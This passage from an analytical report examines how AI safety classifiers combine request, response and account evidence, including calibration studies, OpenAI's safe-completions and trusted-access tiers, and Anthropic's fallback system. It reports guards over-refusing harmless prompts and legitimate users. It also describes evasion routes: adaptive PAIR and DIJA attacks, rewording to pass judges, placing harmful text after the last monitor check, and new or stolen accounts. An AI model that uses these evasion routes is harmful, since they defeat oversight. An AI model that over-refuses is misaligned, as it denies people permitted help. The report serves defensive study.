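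The cascade was less accurate, but it used the judge on only 129 of the 510 requests. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a service with little compute, but the fast score alone used even less compute and had less than half as many false positives. Across a range of security tasks, Mayoral-Vilches found that cascades improved accuracy mainly when the two methods were about equally good and made different mistakes. In finding code vulnerabilities, for example, the fast method scored 84.1%, the judge 88.8% and the cascade 90.2%.

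## Experiments that measure what the request adds to the answer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each changed several parts of their systems at once, so their results can't show how much each kind of evidence contributes. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to measuring this by keeping a classifier fixed and changing its input.

### The request alone, then with the answer

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, took about 6,000 prompts from four public sources and had seven open models answer each one, which gave 41,944 exchanges. Each exchange has a prompt label, taken from the original source, that marks the prompt as malicious or benign. It also has an interaction label, assigned by a Gemini model, that records whether the response went along with a malicious purpose. On a sample of 1,050 exchanges,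 Gemini's labels matched one human annotator's 95% of the time and another's 93%, and the two annotators' labels matched each other 93% of the time.

The prompt label and the interaction label match on only half of the exchanges. About 53% of the prompts are labeled malicious, but only 3.7% of the exchanges were harmful. The outcome also depended heavily on the model. Of the prompts, 509 got a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 got one from all seven. An input classifier therefore can't predict the outcome well unless it has learned how the specific model tends to respond.

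Mishra and colleagues conclude that blocking on the prompt alone turns away many people who would have received a safe answer. Their figures probably overstate this loss, because many of the safe answers are presumably refusals, and a user loses little if a filter blocks a prompt the model would have refused anyway. In addition, about five in six of the malicious labels mark prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions, rather than direct requests for harmful help.

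The team then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full responses and tested each one with and without the response. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the precision and recall on 6,998 test exchanges.

| Classifier | Recall, request only | Recall, request and answer | False-positive rate, request only | False-positive rate, request and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 61.0% | 75.5% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
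| Prompt-Guard-2 | 66.7% | 75.1% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| WildGuard | 59.0% | 75.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| LAYA | 61.4% | 71.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% | 87.6% | 41% | 1.1% |

Adding the answer improved both measures for every classifier. Llama Guard improved the most, partly because it had learned to rely on the answer and did poorly without it. All five classifiers were trained with the answers, and the study did not include one trained on requests alone. The request by itself may therefore be more useful than the table suggests.

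Even the best result would be hard to use for blocking, because at the base rate in the worked example, fewer than one in a hundred of Llama Guard's flags would be correct. Its false-positive rate might be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer attempted attacks than this test set.

### How much of the answer a classifier needs

An exchange classifier can stop a harmful answer early only if the first part gives enough evidence. To test whether it does, Mishra and colleagues cut the answers off at every tenth of their length. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all classification thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.04.

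Llama Guard scored 0.05 with no answer, about 0.78 with the first 30% of the answer and 0.885 with the full answer. The other four classifiers scored between 0.38 and 0.51 with no answer and between 0.65 and 0.71 with the full answer. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their final scores. For four of the five, most of the improvement came from the first 10% of the answer.

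This is probably because a refusal is usually obvious from its opening words. If so, early checks will help less with dual-use requests, where the model refuses neither the consultant nor the intruder and the dangerous detail may come late in the answer.

Repeated checks also add false positives, as does any rule that flags an exchange when either of two signals fires. With the cut-off chosen for full answers, Llama Guard flags almost every exchange before the answer begins, so an operator would need a different cut-off for each stage. Mishra and colleagues did not run the complete monitor, so they have no false-positive or evasion rate for it.

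They also did not test attackers who knew about the checks. Such an attacker could have the model start with harmless text and produce the harmful part after the last check. Checking after every sentence leaves fewer gaps but requires a fast classifier. The label-only guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reads the request and the answer so far in a single pass, about 150 times faster than the reasoning guard. On finished responses, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.773, compared with 0.766 for the reasoning guard. The reasoning guard scored higher on requests, 0.787 to 0.759, mostly because of its results on images.

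Mishra and colleagues suggest limiting what the user sees before an alarm by holding back the start of each answer until the first check and, for the most severe topics, continuing to block based on the request alone.

### Harmless answers that look worse after a bad request

These results show what the answer adds to the request. Measuring the reverse requires keeping the answer the same and changing the request. *Safety Reconstructed* did this by placing each of 250 harmless answers after a safe request and after an unsafe one, then asking each guard to judge the answer.

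Qwen3Guard flagged the same answers 42 percentage points more often after an unsafe request. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. An older test in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* replaced the answer with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank a 63% probability of being safe after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones.

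A suspicious request is evidence about the user, but blocking a harmless answer because of it prevents no harm. If a suspicious request also raises the exchange score, that score already includes part of what a separate input score would add. The operator then needs fitted weights to combine the two scores, as in the worked example.

NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging requests and answers, showed almost no increase. All the answers in the test were harmless, so the test can't show whether these guards would miss a harmful answer written in code that can be understood only by reading the request.

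The guard that *Safety Reconstructed* introduces, LLaDA-Guard, takes a different approach. Instead of predicting a label, it estimates how well each label explains the answer:

score = ln P(answer | request, harmful) − ln P(answer | request, safe)

In principle, this is the log-likelihood ratio of the answer given the request, which Anthropic's separate filters could not estimate. An operator could add it to the log-likelihood ratio of the request without counting any evidence twice. In practice, the separation was good but incomplete, as LLaDA-Guard flagged the harmless answers 6 percentage points more often after unsafe requests. It was also less sensitive to alarming words, flagging 12% of a set of harmless prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito", while the largest Qwen3Guard flagged 20% and WildGuard flagged 23%. The paper does not test LLaDA-Guard against attackers who adapt to it.

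### A score for an answer that does not exist yet

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many rounds, in any order, so it has activations for every position in the answer before it has filled in any words. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) used these activations in a detector called ReFuse.

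ReFuse has two probes. The prompt probe reads the average activation over the words of the request, and the response probe reads the average over 256 blank positions where the answer will go. Each produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system combines them before the model starts writing:

combined score = *λ* × prompt score + (1 − *λ*) × response score

ReFuse refuses the request if the result reaches a cut-off *τ*. Both scores depend only on the request, so ReFuse is an input classifier that scores the same evidence in two ways. The response probe's median score was above 0.99 both for harmful requests that the model answered and for those that it refused, so the probe does not simply predict whether the model will comply.

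To choose *λ* and *τ*, Hazimeh and colleagues tried 99 weights with many cut-offs on a validation set. For each pair, they calculated the share of harmful requests missed and the share of benign requests refused. They kept a pair only if no other pair had a lower rate of one error without a higher rate of the other. The remaining pairs form a curve, and the team chose the point where it bends most sharply, beyond which reducing one error greatly increases the other.

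This method doesn't require estimating how bad each error is, but the sharpest bend may not be the best choice for a service where harmful requests are rare. The validation set was also small, with about 205 requests, half of them benign. One extra false positive changes the measured false-positive rate by about a percentage point, so the set can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

The main test used the model LLaDA-8B and nine sets of harmful prompts. The benign prompts came from ordinary science, mathematics and coding tasks and from XSTest, a collection of safe questions worded like unsafe ones.

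| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks refused | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Prompt probe | 11.3% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Response probe | 11.6% | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| Either probe | 3.7% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% | 0.7% | 15.6% |

The probes had almost the same average but missed different attacks. DIJA, an attack that puts blanks in the request for the model to fill in, succeeded 63% of the time against the prompt probe and 6% against the response probe. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 2% and 30% of the time, respectively. As with Google's cascade, combining detectors with different weaknesses helped far more than one would expect from their averages.

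ReFuse has a much smaller advantage over a rule that blocks when either probe fires. It refused 28 of the 180 XSTest prompts, compared with 36 for the either-probe rule, and gave about the same protection. Results were similar on a closely related model, but on a third, Dream-7B, ReFuse refused slightly more XSTest prompts than the either-probe rule. The comparison also favours ReFuse, because the researchers tuned ReFuse's weight and cut-off together and describe no such search for the either-probe rule. Anthropic tuned both cut-offs of its 2025 system together, and doing the same for the either-probe rule might have removed some of the difference.

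A weighted average of the two scores can improve on a simple rule only when at least one score is in the middle of the range. If both scores are close to 0 or 1, the average is close to 0, *λ*, 1 − *λ* or 1, and applying a cut-off gives the same result as a rule that combines two yes-or-no signals. The response probe's scores were often this extreme. Nine in ten benign requests the model answered scored below 0.001, and half of the harmful requests it answered scored above 0.998.

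WildGuard classified each attack as a success or a failure. Since it tends to label harmless answers as harmful more often when they follow unsafe requests, the success rates may be too high, especially for the model without a defence.

Attackers who can adapt do better against ReFuse. Hazimeh and colleagues gave PAIR's rewriting model the combined score as feedback. With nine rounds of rewriting, it found a successful prompt for 11% of the harmful goals, compared with 0.6% for ordinary PAIR. They did not test attacks that use the probes' internals directly. Such attacks are likely to be stronger, since the one that Alotaibi and Ahmed ran against a prompt probe got every prompt past it.

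### Training a classifier to state the user's purpose

A classifier may make better use of the request if it first has to infer what the user wants. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paved with True Intents* with 1,275 difficult prompts, chosen because a group of classifiers gave them a probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students wrote a one-sentence description of each user's purpose and labelled the prompt safe or harmful.

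The team fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B on this data to output only the label, and another to state the purpose and then the label. The average F1 score on two validation sets was 0.668 for labels alone and 0.750 with the purpose. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 0.687 when it reasoned before giving a label, so training on labels alone did not improve on this.

A further experiment trained the model by rewarding good outputs instead of having it copy examples. Both versions had to state the purpose, but only one was rewarded for matching the human description, as judged by another model. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five public test sets.

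| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 0.749 |
| Fine-tuned on purposes and labels | 0.792 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing guard tested | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 without training | 0.815 |
| Rewarded for correct labels | 0.818 |
| Rewarded for correct labels and purposes | 0.836 |

The reward for an accurate purpose added 0.018, and the 95% intervals for the two rewarded versions barely overlap. The score rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest but fell on two of the other sets. The average still supports training on stated purposes, although the study does not report how either error rate changed at a fixed cut-off.

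The fine-tuned version's errors suggest why the stated purpose matters. On one test set, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often after it had identified the prompt's cover story as the user's purpose. In some other cases, it described the purpose correctly but still flagged a harmless prompt, apparently because of an alarming word.

The students had to infer "purpose" from the prompt alone, without guessing at motives that the text did not support. If the consultant and the intruder send the same request, both get the same description, so this training can't help tell them apart. It can help with a request for malware wrapped in a fictional story. The classifiers read only prompts, so the study does not show how much a stated purpose would add to a score for the answer. Many test prompts contained disguises, but no attacker adapted to the trained classifiers.

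### Disagreement between AI judges

Developers often use language models to label their training and test data, so disagreement between these models affects the results. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 300 requests for advice or automated decisions, in areas such as finance and hiring, and on 56 requests involving violence and other plainly harmful subjects.

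The judges rated each request as safe, dual use or unsafe. These ratings describe the request's risk and only indirectly the user's purpose. Llama 3.3 rated 81% of the advice requests safe and Gemma 3 rated 13% safe, so they disagreed on at least 68% of them. No judge rated more than about 7% of the violent requests safe, but the share rated dual use still ranged from 6% to 35% across judges.

The judges also assessed the safety of GPT-4o mini's responses. In English, pairs of judges agreed on 74% of the responses to advice requests, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the violent requests, agreement was 92% and alpha was 0.60. Many of those responses were refusals, which are easy to recognise as safe.

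Part of the disagreement was about what the rules should be. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. A classifier trained on its labels would block many answers that the other judges rate acceptable, and a test based on the same labels would count those blocks as correct.

Judges also changed their verdicts when the same response was reworded. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on rewordings 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 85%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that attackers could exploit this by rewording harmful text until a judge passes it, though they did not test such an attack.

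### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* tested nine guards across twelve datasets in 2024. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on responses, from MD-Judge. Several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, including many that were wrong.

Attacks made the scores less reliable. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 0.928 but a calibration error of 34.9%. Calibration was generally better on responses to these prompts, but it varied with the responding model. WildGuard's calibration error was 9% on responses from Qwen and 37% on those from Koala, so a service could worsen its guard's calibration by switching to a different responding model.

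Temperature scaling was of limited help. With a temperature fitted on XSTest, the average error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for the original Llama Guard, but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge.

*Safety Reconstructed* reports newer figures for 13 guards on seven test sets. Average calibration errors ranged from 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite model. The largest version of Qwen3Guard, from 2025, had an error of 13.8%, compared with 10.9% for WildGuard, from 2024, so newer guards are not necessarily better calibrated. Qwen3Guard's error ranged from 3% on one set of responses to 27% on one set of requests. An operator who combines its scores on requests and responses therefore can't assume that a score of 0.9 means the same thing for both.

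The measured errors are large enough to give an overconfident classifier too much weight in the fused decision, as happened in the worked example. Suppose half of the exchanges in a test are harmful and the two scores are independent. The request score is calibrated and gives a 10% probability of harm, or odds of 1 to 9. The answer score is 0.99, but only 80% of the exchanges with that score are harmful. This 19-point gap is about the size of WildGuard's average error on responses in 2024.

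| | Odds from the answer | Combined odds | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score taken at face value | 99 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Answer score corrected to 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Any request score below 20% would bring the combined probability under one half with the corrected score, but it would have to be below 1% with the original score. The operator would therefore nearly always follow the original score, whatever the request score was.

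Calibration also determines how many exchanges a system passes on for further review. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard that decides a case itself only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. When trained with a penalty for miscalibration, the guard decided 73–78% of cases on three kinds of test it had not seen before. A version trained without the penalty also looked accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer, which would have left more for human reviewers or a larger model to judge.

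## OpenAI's shift from judging intent to judging answers, and its use of account risk

A classifier trained to describe a user's purpose still can't distinguish a consultant from an intruder when both send the same request. In August 2025, OpenAI researchers argued that safety training should focus on what the answer contains instead of depending on a judgment of the user's intent. During 2026, the company began using evidence about the user again, but drew it from the account instead of a single prompt.

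### Why a prompt is a poor guide to intent

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of one request. Both ask for the electrical set-up needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but one reads like a physics exercise and the other is blunter. OpenAI's o3 model, which had been trained either to comply or to refuse, answered the physics version in full and refused the blunter one. Someone planning a fireworks display or someone building a bomb could have written either version, and the answer would have been equally useful to both.

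For dual-use requests, then, the wording has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and attackers can choose whichever wording works. Training a model only to comply or refuse makes this worse, because the model can't give a less detailed answer instead. In virology, for instance, a general explanation would meet many of the legitimate needs and give an attacker little.

OpenAI therefore changed the policy that the model learns, so that the model considers whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action" rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. A user who asks how car thieves work, for instance, can get a broad overview of well-known methods but no practical guidance.

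Intent still matters in one case, when a user openly states a plan to hurt someone. The model should then refuse even general information that it would give anyone else. Yuan and colleagues describe no matching rule that allows restricted detail when a user states a good purpose. This resembles the one-way rule from the worked example, in which the request can lower the cut-off but never raise it, so attackers gain nothing by claiming to be professionals.

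### How the reward works

The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples that reason about the written policy and then choose one of three responses: a full answer, a partial answer without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. OpenAI calls the method *safe-completions*. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

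reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the models that produce them read the prompt together with the final answer, as an exchange classifier does. A serious violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by offering useful alternatives. With invented scores for a dual-use question, the rewards might be:

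| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Overview without operational detail | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

OpenAI multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a combined score of 0 however helpful it is. If OpenAI added them instead, a dangerous answer with 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety would score almost as high as a bare refusal.

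The reward does not depend on who is asking, so the consultant and the intruder both get the overview, which is less than the consultant needs.

### Results for benign, dual-use and malicious prompts

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. For the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe-completions but also differed in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model graded the answers for safety and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

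| Prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Helpfulness, controlled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Higher | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Higher | 9 percentage points higher | Small gain |
| Malicious | Similar | 10 percentage points higher | Gain of more than 1 point |

The controlled pair gives better evidence about the training method, and it supports the claim that judging answers helps most when intent is unclear. The new method was slightly less safe in one area, malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

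The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts means less than it seems to. On the rating scale, a plain refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without giving any of the content the user wanted.

The labels "benign", "dual-use" and "malicious" also came from a classifier that used only the prompt. Yuan and colleagues say it leaned conservative and labeled some arguably dual-use prompts malicious, so some of the helpfulness gain in the malicious group may have gone to people with ordinary purposes. Labels based only on prompts can't reveal intent that the prompts don't show. The results compare prompts by their wording rather than by who wrote them, and they don't show how often a legitimate professional got too little help.

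Failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the controlled pair, both methods were equally safe on these prompts, but helpfulness rose by about half a point.

A model trained on automatic scores may learn to score well without giving better answers, so the team also asked people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% of those from refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The prompts came from ordinary traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method works against attackers who adapt to it.

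### From the prompt to the account

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) returned to the problem of intent with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to repair the code or to attack a system that runs it. Partial answers work poorly here because a defender often needs the same working detail as an attacker.

For GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that month, OpenAI tracked strikes against each account and routed some high-risk traffic to a less capable model. A month later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company had stopped these downgrades and was combining blocks on individual messages with account-level thresholds that could lead to human review.

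A test of GPT-5.3-Codex shows why keeping a record of each account's activity is useful. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of the requests in a cyber test set when allowed up to 200 attempts per request. A service that counts an account's blocked attempts can intervene long before the user has made 200 of them.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates as having "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model learned a second, stricter refusal boundary for cyber requests, which rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard boundary allows. OpenAI applies the stricter boundary to accounts it assesses as higher risk, and gives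 its monitoring systems more context on these users.

The card describes the assessment only in general terms. When an account reaches a set level of risk in the monitoring systems, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. Signs of misuse include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, tighten the restrictions on it, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI has a separate system that combines safety signals across ChatGPT conversations.

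OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, the share of accounts it labels higher risk, or the error rates of those labels. It keeps some details out of the public card because they could help attackers. But a false-positive rate would reveal little about how to avoid detection, and without one, outsiders can't tell how many legitimate users face the stricter boundary.

### A conditional threshold inside the model

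The two boundaries work as a conditional threshold, like the one derived in the worked example, with the account's record in place of the suspicious request. An invented example shows what such a record could add. Suppose that a service receives 10,000 identical dual-use security requests, 100 of them from intruders, and sorts the accounts into three groups:

| Account | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Probability of harm |
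|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| Ordinary | 58 | 6,700 | 0.9% |
| Verified | 2 | 3,000 | 0.07% |

A rule based only on the text would have to treat all 10,000 alike. Refusing them all would turn away 99 legitimate users for each intruder stopped. Refusing only the higher-risk accounts would turn away five legitimate users for each intruder stopped, but would stop only 40 of the 100 intruders. Refusing everyone except verified users would stop 98 intruders but turn away 6,900 legitimate users, about 70 for each intruder stopped.

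If the service also had the answer score from the worked example, and account status and answer score were independent, the cut-off should be 0.72 lower for higher-risk accounts than for ordinary ones, and 0.59 higher for verified accounts. Five in six requests from higher-risk accounts are still harmless, so a label may justify stricter treatment even if it is wrong about most of the requests it affects.

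Astra has no numerical cut-off of this kind. OpenAI trained it to treat categories of request differently, and the account's status determines which boundary applies. Doing this in the model has the advantage that the stricter boundary does not have to mean a flat refusal. In biology, where OpenAI trained a similar option, Astra gives partial answers to a wider range of dual-use prompts.

A jailbreak may get past either boundary, because the model itself enforces both. OpenAI therefore also varies the checks around the model. For users outside the trusted access programme, its misuse monitor blocks help with large-scale vulnerability research and with developing chained exploits, while verified users can get some of this help.

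### What the jailbreak tests measure

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak tests (margin of error 88% to 94%), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (54% to 64%). The difference is much larger than the margins of error, but it does not isolate the effect of the account signal. The tests covered only the model, without the classifiers and other safeguards around it, and OpenAI gives one figure for Astra instead of one for each boundary. The improvement is therefore mainly evidence about the new training against jailbreaks.

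The choice of attacks also favoured Astra. Other AI models had generated the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score badly. To make the test more informative, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

A model can also get a high refusal score by refusing legitimate requests. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the same attacks, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a tendency to over-refuse. In a biology test, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but refusals of benign requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

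To measure what account risk adds, OpenAI would have to send the same attacks and legitimate requests to Astra under both boundaries. It would also need to know how often its assessment puts legitimate users under the stricter one. The card reports a safety score of 0.977 for the stricter biology boundary but no rate of unnecessary refusals.

### Verified identity as evidence in the user's favour

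Account evidence can also lower the estimated risk. In the invented example, verified accounts sent 30% of the benign requests but 2% of the harmful ones, which gives verification a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. OpenAI's programme for verified users, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Anthropic also has a verification programme.

At first, users verified their identity mainly to keep access they already had. Any logged-in user could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cyber abilities, but people who often used the riskier dual-use functions had to prove their identity. OpenAI restricted access to Astra more tightly from the start. Fortune (2026) reports that a small group of testers, including the US government, got the model's full cyber abilities first. OpenAI planned to extend access once it was confident the model had "the right calibration".

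Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, while Red also covers penetration testing and the development of exploits. The Astra card shows how much difference Blue's settings can make to the share of tasks that a model completes:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
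| Simulating an attack | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

A proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is real, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. Astra almost never provides one under standard settings. Some limits remain even with Blue, under which Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

These figures measure how the settings change the model's behaviour, not how accurately OpenAI chooses who gets those settings. OpenAI has not published the share of Daybreak members who misuse their access or the share of legitimate applicants it turns down.

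Members don't necessarily get the results in the table, either. According to OpenAI, as of November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol but left Astra's standard safeguards in place. Reduced refusals on Astra required Red, which has stronger verification and, with a few exceptions, is open only to organisations. It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a more capable model, because each mistake could do more damage. But it means a consultant who works alone generally can't use Astra to write exploits for a client's penetration test, even after passing the identity check.

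Verification establishes who the consultant is, but not whether the owner of a given network has agreed to the test. Members must promise to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI continues to monitor them. OpenAI also keeps reduced refusals off by default, so approved users have to turn them on for the work that needs them.

### Objections and OpenAI's replies

A banned user can open a new account with no record. In the invented example, if 30 of the 40 intruders on higher-risk accounts switched to new accounts, the stricter boundary would stop only 10 of them while still turning away 200 legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its controls may fail to recognise banned users who return under new identities. An attacker can also spread small, permissible steps across several accounts, a tactic that Astra's threat model includes.

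The strict default handles this problem better than the risk score does. If a new account on Astra behaves as in OpenAI's test, it completes only 2.4% of the exploit-writing tasks, so an intruder gains little by starting again with a new account. But the same default applies to every honest new user.

Stolen accounts are more dangerous because they come with someone else's good reputation. Suppose 20 of the 58 intruders on ordinary accounts got hold of verified ones. Then 22 of the roughly 3,000 requests from verified accounts would be harmful, or 0.7%, slightly more than the 0.6% for ordinary accounts. Verification would no longer be evidence of good intent, and relaxing the boundary for verified users would help the attackers most.

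In response, OpenAI required individual members who use its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 2026. This setting disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI later also required a physical security key. These measures make it much harder to steal an account by tricking its owner into revealing a password, but they don't stop a verified person from misusing the service. OpenAI lists work outside the approved scope as a separate risk.

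Access can also reach people OpenAI has not checked. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that partner companies will be able to build the models into products for their own clients. OpenAI accepts in the article that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks, but argues that defenders need them.

The most direct harm from a risk score is to the legitimate users it mislabels. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, collects complaints from users of OpenAI's coding tool, who say ordinary words such as "token" or "scan" set off the cyber classifier. They also report that one flag can affect later, unrelated sessions, and that logging out doesn't clear it. These are individual reports on a personal blog, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

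OpenAI concedes that action against accounts is "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field and that it may flag valuable defensive work. Its remedy is trusted access, which works only if wrongly flagged users can get through verification. Some of the complaints describe flags that blocked verification itself. Another post by Vaughan (2026) mentions waits of several weeks.

In August 2026, OpenAI allowed no second attempt or appeal after a failed verification, and its support staff could not change the result. It had also withdrawn Blue access from some individuals because of a fault in its verification process, and it apologised for this. Such mistakes are hard to avoid completely, which makes the lack of an appeal more serious.

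Risk scores can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose each flag has a likelihood ratio of 10 and an account starts with odds of misuse of 1 to 9,999. Five independent flags would raise the probability of misuse to 91%. But if all five occur because the user tests networks for a living, the last four add almost no evidence and the probability stays at about 0.1%. Treating flags as independent over the life of an account would repeat the mistake from the worked example about biologists.

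The flags are often wrong on difficult cases. In a test of GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor on deliberately hard examples, only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were high-risk or harmful. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary traffic, but a security consultant's work may be closer to the hard examples than to ordinary use.

The stricter boundary can then reinforce the error. Once an account has the higher-risk label, the same work leads to more refusals, and closer monitoring may produce more flags. If the service counts these as new evidence, the score rises although the user's behaviour hasn't changed. An operator could prevent this by counting only what the standard settings would have flagged, and by having the monitor judge each answer without knowing the account's label. OpenAI does not say whether it does either. Its deeper reviews could catch some of these errors, because a reviewer can recognise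 that many flags have one innocent cause.

Privacy limits the use of account risk, because assessing an account over time requires OpenAI to keep information about what people ask. Some business customers have an agreement under which OpenAI retains none of their data. If these customers are outside the trusted access programme, the GPT-5.4 safeguards block individual messages that a classifier flags as high risk. For customers without such an agreement, OpenAI can monitor use over time and act against malicious accounts later. Moderation for customers with more privacy therefore depends more on judging single messages, the kind of judgment safe-completions was meant to avoid.

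Developers who build apps on OpenAI's models face a similar choice. They can send an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI restrict one abuser instead of the whole app, but also lets it link that person's requests to each other. Daybreak has stricter requirements. Individual applicants must verify their identity, and approval does not include an agreement that OpenAI will retain no data. A consultant who wants fuller answers about a client's network therefore has to give up anonymity and, without a separate agreement, may have to let OpenAI keep the conversations.

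## Claude Fable 5 and the cost of not knowing who is asking

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone else with stronger safeguards than it had ever applied to a model. A consultant at one of the chosen organisations could therefore get help through Mythos that they could not get as an ordinary Fable customer. Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were, but it had to choose one policy for Fable users it didn't know, and it revised that policy twice in two months.

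### A launch that blocked most biology

Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor). When a classifier fired, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallbacks.

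That average doesn't show how the policy affected biologists, because most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable was asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the question went to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question received a normal answer.

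Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that approach, partly because the new models could do real laboratory planning and design. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The purpose of a request is also often unclear from its wording. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

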